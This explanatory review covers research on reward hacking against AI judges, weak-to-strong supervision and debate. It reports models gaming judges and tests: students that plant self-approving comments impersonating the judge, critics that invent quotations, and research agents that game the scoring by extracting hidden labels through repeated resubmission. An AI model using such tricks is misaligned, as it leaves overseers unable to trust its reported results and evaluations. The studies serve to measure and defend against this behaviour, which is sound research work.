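Lyu and colleagues trained one small student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on maths problems with whole-number answers. They used seven judges, ranging from half a billion to 35 billion parameters, and gave each the correct answer to compare against. They studied 14 patterns, most from earlier work on fooling judges, including a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:", and a short statement in French that the answer is correct.

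The student almost never writes these patterns unprompted. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them. They took 2,000 of the student's own correct answers, replaced some with the patterns, and fine-tuned the student on the result. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the student so that every pattern had each share once. How often a student wrote a pattern was therefore independent of how easily the judge accepted it. The researchers then measured both, recorded the exposures, and started training. A separate answer checker, which had no effect on the reward, recorded which accepted answers were wrong.

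A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row. The student exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in 6, and the highest propensity in 2. In five of the 12 runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

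The false-positive rate alone was still useful for predicting whether the student would exploit a pattern at all. It ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure was clearly better at predicting which pattern the student would exploit first, and it also roughly predicted when. Doubling a pattern's exposure about halved the time until the student exploited it.

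In further runs, the researchers tested predictions they had recorded beforehand. In six runs they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In four other runs they blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw, and exposure predicted correctly in three. When they blocked the pattern that had come first in the original run, the student began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later.

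A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the student could exploit it. One judge was fine-tuned from another to check maths. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but the student exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and the original on 13%.

All the exploitation happened on hard prompts. Before training, the student could solve about 17% of the hard problems and 76% of the easy ones. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, the student exploited the judge on the hard set alone in seven pairs and never on the easy set alone. The group formula explains most of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers on hard prompts and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much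 advantage on a hard prompt as on an easy one. A pattern also has to beat the group average to spread. One that the judge accepts 61% of the time can spread if the average acceptance rate is 20% but becomes less common if it is 65%. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

The same logic explains why the first exploit did not always last. As it fills the groups, their average acceptance rate rises towards the exploit's own, and from then on only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In a repeat of the run with the boast and the theorems, the claim about theorems began to rise 20 steps after the boast and had replaced it by the end. In the original run, the claim about theorems had already disappeared from the student's answers, so the boast remained. Exposure before training therefore predicts which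 exploit appears first, but not which one the student ends with.

The study's main weakness is that the patterns were planted. Planted examples replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning set in the main runs. In the three control runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The 12 successes also come from only three starting versions of one small student. The experiment gives good evidence about which of several available loopholes a student takes first, but very little about how often a larger model would find one unaided, and larger models may find patterns that nobody has listed.

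But rarity may offer less protection in a longer training run. Lyu and colleagues generated 76,800 answers per run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week run that produced more than 100 million attempts at tasks. A pattern that appears once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times in that run.

### Judges with known biases

Empty answers are easy to recognise. Cues such as tone and self-praise are harder to study because they can appear in good answers too, and a real judge has many biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding one known bias at a time. In its test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against a rubric and another checks for a chosen cue. The student's reward is the first score, plus 0.5 if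 the cue is present. This is the formula r = q + b·s with b = 0.5, except that q now ranges from 0 to 1.

The student was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were the larger Qwen3.5-27B, so the reviewer was not weak in the usual sense. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained the student with GRPO on two kinds of task, following detailed instructions and answering health questions. For each kind, they tried four cues: particular words, a fixed layout, a kindly tone and self-praise. They counted hacking as starting at the training step where the gap between the biased and unbiased scores had widened and the cue had become common among top-scoring answers. Because the exact thresholds are a matter of choice, they tried 12 combinations and used the step that came up most often.

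Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, with very different onsets:

| Task | Cue | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Kindly tone | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio compares how common the cue was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If P is the share of good answers that contain the cue and P′ the share of bad ones, it is

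[P / (1 − P)] / [P′ / (1 − P′)]

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the student was slow to find it in both tasks. Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that the student finds a cue sooner when the cue is already more common in good answers, because the reward for quality then helps it spread. The covariance rule, Cov(s, r) = Cov(s, q) + b × Var(s), implies the same result, since Cov(s, q) is negative when the odds ratio is below 1.

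Six runs are not many, and some of the researchers' other results count against this explanation. When they repeated two of the settings with the bonus at 0.3, particular words in health answers had a lower odds ratio than layout in the instruction task (0.79 against 0.88) but took hold much sooner, at step 133 compared with 316. The order also didn't match the odds ratios with the bonus at 1.0. The comparison isn't clean because the tasks differ, but something besides the odds ratio must matter.

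How quickly a cue spreads may well depend on how often the student produces it. Under the covariance rule, a rare cue has a small variance and so spreads slowly at first, and in the work of Lyu and colleagues it has a low exposure. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rarity is why no hacking appeared in the two remaining settings, a kindly tone in the instruction task and a fixed layout in health answers. They expect that longer training might have produced it, but they did not test this. How hard a cue is to produce also seems to matter. When they asked the student to use each cue, it managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Layout was also the only cue that spread slowly after its onset.

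In some runs, the hacking made the student worse. On a separate test of instruction following, the student scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a bias, and 23.7 after learning to praise itself. On health questions, the scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The student that learned to use particular words in health answers still improved, to 44.4, but less than it would have without the bias. A student can get worse even though the reviewer gives more credit for a perfect answer than for the cue, because when quality comes in degrees, a cue worth 0.5 can outweigh any loss of quality smaller than 0.5.

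Developers don't normally know which bias to look for, so Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores in the training log, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early answers with late ones, picks a possible cue, counts how often it appears at different steps, and searches more closely around the point where it began to spread. The better of two versions detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking began was off by an average of 20 steps from the reference. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also detected the hacking every time but dated it less accurately. A simpler monitor, which read the student's reasoning at 16 fixed points without comparing them, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

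All six of those runs contained hacking, and each had a single bias that left visible traces in the text. The test therefore doesn't measure the detector's false-alarm rate on runs without hacking, where style may change because the answers are improving.

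## Does a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels copy its mistakes?

A student trained on a reviewer's labels may learn to predict those labels instead of the correct answers. Researchers usually call the reviewer the supervisor in this setting. In experiments, students have copied some of their supervisors' mistakes but rarely all of them, and they copy more when the mistakes follow a learnable pattern.

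### The human simulator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this worry in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and understands what is happening there much better than the people watching through a camera. The owners use human-labelled examples to train the system to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The system could learn to report what it knows, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera feed would believe and say that instead. The report calls the second kind of system a human simulator. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, a truthful system answers that the diamond is gone, while a human simulator answers that it is safe.

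Let y(x) be the true answer to question x and h(x) the label a person gives. Training penalises the system whenever its answer differs from h(x). The simulator always answers h(x), so it incurs no penalty, but the truthful system answers y(x) and incurs one whenever the label is wrong. If developers use only questions that people can answer reliably, both policies fit the data perfectly, and the outcome depends on other things, such as which policy the network learns more easily. If some labels are wrong, the simulator fits better, and collecting more labels of the same quality doesn't solve the problem.

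### Random and systematic mistakes

Whether a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes depends on how they are distributed. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false, 100 on each of ten topics, and gets 200 wrong. The student can already distinguish true statements from false ones, but it has to learn from the labels how to answer. Suppose that for each topic it learns either to give the correct label or to give the opposite one, whichever matches more of the supervisor's labels.

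| Where the 200 wrong labels fall | Student's accuracy | Student's agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in every topic | 100% | 80% |
| All 100 in each of two topics | 80% | 100% |
| 60 in each of three topics, 20 spread thinly over the rest | 70% | 86% |

In all three cases, the supervisor is 80% accurate overall, but its mistakes are distributed differently across topics. When the mistakes are spread evenly, the true answer matches 80 out of 100 labels in every topic, so the student corrects them all. When the supervisor gets two topics backwards, the opposite of the true answer matches every label there, so the student copies every mistake. When the supervisor is wrong 60% of the time on three topics, the student is wrong all the time on them, which makes it less accurate than the supervisor.

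Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for each question. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly and ended up little better than it. They then flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as that supervisor's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels were.

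In another experiment, the researchers made copying as easy as possible by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

A student may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so are good at predicting what people will say. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that the results of their main experiments, in which small models made the mistakes, may be too optimistic.

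### The 2023 experiments

Those experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and then fine-tuned a larger model on the small model's labels. They did this with 22 yes-or-no language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics and common sense, with chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and with the human preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

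The students' lead over their supervisors varied widely. On the language benchmarks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, they recovered over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. On the ChatGPT preferences, they usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This last result is the least encouraging for developers, because they use reward models like these to train other students.

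Outperforming the supervisor is also a weak standard. On chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training on the labels had made the model show less of the chess ability it already had.

Changes in accuracy during training suggest that students were copying their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it can't have been memorising individual examples and was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by about 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked,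 a method that doesn't require correct labels.

Burns and colleagues also measured shared mistakes directly, by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, both must be wrong on at least 10%. Some of these shared mistakes aren't copied, because the student would have made them anyway. Goel and colleagues found that models often go wrong on the same questions.

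Larger students matched their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This is surprising, because training pushed all the students to match the labels and the larger ones had more capacity to do so. It must be partly because larger models get more answers right. Burns and colleagues also suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

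A student can still represent the correct answer internally when it repeats its supervisor's mistake. The researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier to read answers from the models' final internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% after the models had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier to extract, but training the classifier still requires correct labels.

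One objection is that the language models had probably seen similar questions with good answers in their original training text. A repeat of the test therefore used image models whose original training included no labels. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of images. The best student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so it recovered 42% of the gap without having seen the answers beforehand.

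### Rewarding the student for disagreeing

If a strong student knows better than its supervisor, training can encourage it to keep its own view. Burns and colleagues did this with a confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question, let f be the student's probability of yes and f_w the supervisor's. Let f̂ be the student's own answer turned into a firm verdict, which is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

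L = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a mismatch between a predicted probability and its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)f_w + α·f̂.

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.1 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.9. Plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student still judges the statement true.

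With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced copying, as the student's agreement with the supervisor fell mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more closely than its training labels.

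The method strengthens whatever the student already leans towards, so it needs a student whose early guesses are better than its supervisor's. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also sets the threshold so that half the answers in each batch count as yes, which assumes that developers know roughly how many should be yes. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the average gap recovered was only 0.046, although the method still helped on several tasks.

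No remedy in the study worked on every task. Passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess, hardly at all on the language benchmarks, and not at all on the ChatGPT preferences. On the preferences, training the student first on the text of the answers, without the ratings, raised the share of the performance gap it recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

### Why a student might fail to copy

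Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that in some settings a student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount it fails to copy. They consider models that predict a number, and measure the distance d between two models as the average squared difference between their predictions. The student chooses, from all the functions it can represent, the one closest to the supervisor. If those functions include the true one and form a convex set (so that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set), then

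d(student, truth) ≤ d(supervisor, truth) − d(student, supervisor)

The last term is called the misfit. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 5 − 4 = 1.

The proof is geometric. The student's possible functions can be represented as a flat region, with the supervisor as a point above it. The student ends up at the point of the region nearest the supervisor. The truth also lies in the region. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student slightly towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The longest side runs from the supervisor to the truth, which gives the inequality.

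A student flexible enough to match every label has no misfit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will improve on its supervisor. The convexity condition holds when developers train only a model's last linear layer, but not generally when they fine-tune the whole network. The student must also be able to represent the true answers, at least approximately. A student that can't will also disagree with its supervisor, but its misfit won't indicate improvement.

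Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop that last condition for students that project the labels onto what they can represent. Such a student's error is

error it would have even with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent

In Li and Cai's example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 when trained with one set and 6 with the other. These figures are consistent with a supervisor error made up of two parts, of size 4 and 1, and a student that would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the small part, and 2 + 4 = 6 if it can represent only the large one. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake, and Li and Cai show that in general you cannot tell which supervisor suits a given student from unlabelled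 data alone.

Classification needs a different argument. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studied film reviews with a crude supervisor, which called a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if the reverse was true. A student that saw only word counts could copy this rule exactly by ignoring every other word. The paper's student instead used numerical summaries of each review's meaning. A negative review that mentions an "incredible" waste of time means much the same as many negative reviews that the rule labels correctly. If the student gives similar reviews the same label, it can't copy the mistake without also getting many of those reviews wrong.

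The expansion condition makes this precise. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews, and let p be its share of all the correctly labelled ones. Expansion with constant c means that more than a share c × p of the mislabelled reviews have a neighbour in that set, where neighbours are paraphrases of each other. If α is the supervisor's error rate, and the student fits the labels reasonably well, its true error is at most

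[2α / (1 − 2α)] × (share of reviews where paraphrasing changes its answer) + (its disagreement with the labels) + α × (1 − 1.5c)

A large c makes the last term negative, and the student can then be more accurate than its supervisor. Lang and colleagues estimated c with the help of paraphrases written by language models:

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
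| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Bound on student's error (sharper version) | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive reviews, where the supervisor was wrong three times as often. The theory correctly distinguished the two cases, but two classes in one dataset are a small test.

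### Why a strong enough student might copy after all

These results depend on the student being unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes, or being stopped before it does. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assume that the student has more capacity than its teacher, is more heavily regularised (penalised to keep it simple), or stops training early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses a model in which stopping early can help because the student has learned the parts of the teacher's function that are no more complex than the true one, but has barely begun to learn the more complex parts.

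Bayesian reasoning suggests that these protections weaken as students get stronger and labels more plentiful. Imagine an ideal student that compares two explanations of its labels. On the noise explanation, the labels are the truth with a random 20% reversed. On the imitation explanation, they are the output of a supervisor that the student can predict exactly. The noise explanation gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.2, while the imitation explanation gives every label a probability of 1. A correct label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of imitation by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a wrong one by 1/0.2 = 5. Ten labels, eight of them correct, multiply the odds by

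1.25⁸ × 5² ≈ 149

Even if the student started with odds of a million to one in favour of the noise explanation, about 28 labels would make the odds even. If the mistakes were random, no student could predict them, and more labels would only help it learn the correct answers.

A student with more capacity than its supervisor may still be unable to simulate it, because imitating another network's exact errors may take far more capacity than that network has. This may be why the larger students in the 2023 experiments copied fewer mistakes. But Burns and colleagues expect perfect imitation from plain fine-tuning on unlimited data. If the capacity explanation and their expectation are both right, copying should fall as students grow and then rise again beyond some size or amount of data. Nobody has found where that rise begins for large language models.

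The effect of more data does appear in a very small network. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a student trained on 75, 2,000 or 20,000 examples labelled by a weak model. With 75, the student fitted every label and was about as accurate as its supervisor on new examples. With 2,000, it became more accurate than its supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. This decline looks like the student copying its supervisor's mistakes, but the only evidence of copying is the change in accuracy.

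### Filtering the labels

Developers can also remove labels that are likely to be wrong. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-Strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B supervise the much larger Llama 3 70B on grade-school maths. The supervisor answered each question ten times, and the researchers fine-tuned the student only on the questions to which the supervisor gave the same answer often enough.

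Strict filtering made the labels more accurate but removed hard questions. In one analysis, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. Shi and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned student answer the discarded questions, and again kept only its consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both the filtered labels and these answers.

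Accuracy rose from 75.20% with unfiltered labels to 80.28% after the initial filtering and 81.50% after the added stage. This raised the share of the gap recovered, measured between the supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers, from 7% to 99% and then 121%. These increases are large because the gap was small. The figures imply accuracies of about 74.8% for the supervisor and 80.4% for the strong model. A result above 100% means that training on correct answers did not produce the best accuracy the model could reach.

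Shi and colleagues attribute the poor baseline to the student overfitting wrong labels, but they infer this from accuracy and do not count copied mistakes. Filtering by consistency removes questions that the supervisor answers inconsistently, but a supervisor with a systematic misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. Burns and colleagues had less success with a simpler filter based on the supervisor's confidence, which helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy.

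### Mistakes the supervisor cannot see

A student might match its supervisor wherever the supervisor can check and go wrong elsewhere. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in students that had a second goal. Weak models taught strong ones to prefer harmless answers, while another part of the training worked against this by either directly rewarding harmful choices or teaching helpfulness. As expected, the second goal caused some new mistakes about harm, and Yang and colleagues examined where these fell.

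They counted a model as knowing the answer to a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer with at least 75% confidence. Their deception score is

new mistakes on cases the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't / all new mistakes

If the second goal causes 200 new mistakes and 60 of them are on such cases, the score is 30%. Yang and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in almost all their experiments, and the score rose as the gap in ability between the two models grew. Using an intermediate model between the two reduced the score somewhat.

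The score is not enough to show deception. If 30% of the answers at risk were ones that only the strong model knew, random damage would also give a score of 30%. A stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, so the score can rise with ability even if the student isn't choosing which answers to get wrong. The study measures where mistakes occur when developers add a conflicting goal, not whether the student copies its supervisor's mistakes. The harm it finds is nearly the reverse of copying, because the student departs from the standard its supervisor taught. This is still a practical problem, since a supervisor can't correct mistakes it doesn't recognise.

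### Automated research on the problem

In 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search for better methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a base model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

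Many of their methods used the student's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One, which recovered 78%, estimated how likely each label was to be wrong from signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the untrained student leaned the other way. It combined this estimate with the student's leaning to correct the labels, trained the student on them, and then used the improved student to correct them again. Another, which recovered 93%, searched the student's internal activity, without using labels, for a signal that separated better answers from worse ones. It gave the most weight to examples where that signal agreed with the supervisor. Wen and colleagues report accuracy but did not measure how often the student shared the supervisor's mistakes, so reduced copying is a plausible but untested explanation of the gains.

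The 97% is probably too high an estimate of how well the best method works in general. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a tuning set. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Others extracted the hidden labels. On a yes-or-no task, an agent can find the correct answer by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rises. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

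On other tasks the agents avoided the weak supervisor. In maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. In coding, they ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model's programs were correct. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

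Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to maths and coding, changing only their settings. The better one recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The other recovered 75% on maths but made the student worse on coding, where it relied on the untrained student's poor guesses.

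The gains did not carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4 with preference data, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point, within the noise. They think the initial preferences they measured in the model were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of asking for those preferences might have worked. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues name the method that had recovered 78%, so the method behind the 97% has apparently not been tried in production.

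## What happens when a stronger model is trained against a weaker AI judge?

When a reviewer gives verdicts instead of labels, a student model can learn to write wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind documented this in detail by training a student from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller Flash Lite judge. The student began slightly less accurate than the judge on the maths problems but soon overtook it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the run.

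The student reasoned in private and then wrote a solution, and the judge saw only the solution. The researchers instructed the judge to decide whether the final answer was correct and to ignore persuasive language.

### Training against the judge alone

The student's accuracy rose and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, even on problems not used in training. In every setup the researchers tried, a single student trained directly on the judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge.

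To track how reliable the judge was, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and one that guesses has an MCC of about 0. In the invented example of the two maths students, the persuasive student lowers the judge's MCC from 0.71 to 0.40. The accurate student leaves the judge's error rates unchanged but still lowers its MCC slightly, to 0.66, because wrong answers become rarer. A small fall in MCC therefore doesn't prove hacking. In the DeepMind run, MCC fell steadily and wrong answers became more common, so that harmless explanation doesn't apply.

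The student's most common trick was to add comments approving its own solution, written in the voice of the judge or of an opponent called Bob. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The student also wrote in an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts, and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge never changed during training, so the student's answers must have caused this.

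In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The student had to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon if the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. It reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not still be in the pile, and answered 2⁷ = 128. This assumes that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, but the secretary may have typed it already, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be missing from it, which makes k + 2 possibilities. Adding these up for every set of remaining letters gives 704. After its solution, the student wrote that Bob could find no flaws, that the judge would follow the logic, and that this was an "Easy win." The judge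 repeated the student's argument and accepted 128.

The student's prompt may have encouraged this trick, because it mentioned both Bob and a judge who might be less capable than the student. A student with a reason to write about its judge is more likely to impersonate it by chance, so in Lyu and colleagues' terms, the trick has higher exposure.

Early in training, the student seems to have won approval more easily with right answers than with disguised wrong ones. In a separate run, the researchers told the student to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but during training the student learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as without it.

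The judge-trained student also earned nearly as much approval on new problems as on its training problems, whereas a student trained on the answer key earned much less reward on new problems than on old ones. This difference grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which the judge makes exploitable mistakes could teach a student a habit that it uses everywhere.

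### Adding a critic

In the debate runs, the same model learned two roles. As the student, it wrote a solution, and as the critic, it argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. The student's reward was r, the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. After training, developers would keep only the student's first answer, so Kenton and colleagues don't mind if the critic argues unfairly, as long as its arguments lead to better solutions.

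| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stayed roughly level |

The estimate that the critic recovered 45% of the gap is imprecise. The published error ranges imply that the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 75%, and those ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The answer-key figure also comes from a single run.

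The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer with the critic present. Slower learning could explain part of this, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions, and a student that learns more slowly should take longer to hack its judge. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and in late debate runs the student had not started using impersonation, though it still took shortcuts.

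Some of the critic's objections were good. In one case, the student had found a minimum by using a boundary value that no permitted numbers could reach. The critic pointed this out within its 100-word limit, and the judge rejected the answer.

But the critic also learned to hack the judge. Its default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did so, but later it rarely did, because it earned a high reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws.

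Without a length limit, the critic's critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, and the student's accuracy collapsed. This is probably because a critic that always wins leaves the student with the same low reward for right and wrong answers. The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones in proportion to the excess. All three limits worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. Such short limits may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

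The model could have been a better critic. In a further experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train it to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may change its verdict too rarely, or respond to arguments too inconsistently, for a truthful critic to learn how to persuade it.

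### A weaker judge and some failed remedies

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reviews to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the student very quickly learned to exploit this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the student reply to the critic helped more, raising accuracy almost to the level of debate with the normal judge. But the arguments got worse. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the student had misread the question, and the student replied with capital letters and accusations.

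Two remedies that did not use a critic failed. The first showed the judge two solutions and rewarded the one it preferred, in the hope that a correct solution would help the judge spot a wrong one. The student hacked this judge faster than one that saw a single solution, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. This test was preliminary and had no separate validation problems. The second remedy made the student write its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check one by one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because following the format left the student less capacity for mathematics.

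### Does the gap between student and judge matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the student. Their experiments show that weakening a judge speeds up hacking, but they don't separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of the gap between judge and student. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by pairing two small students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with judges of several sizes. The students answered grade-school maths problems, and the judges marked their work without seeing the correct answers.

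In every run where Wang recorded the judge's verdicts, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, but no pairing of student and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points. Some students got much worse. After 150 steps against a judge with one billion parameters, the smaller student was right only 2% of the time, and the judge accepted nearly every answer. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger student gained 5.4 points, so the judge was at least part of the reason for that student's lack of progress. The smaller student made no clear gain with either reward.

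The students in these runs mostly wrote fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. For example, a judge with seven billion parameters accepted a solution in which the student worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

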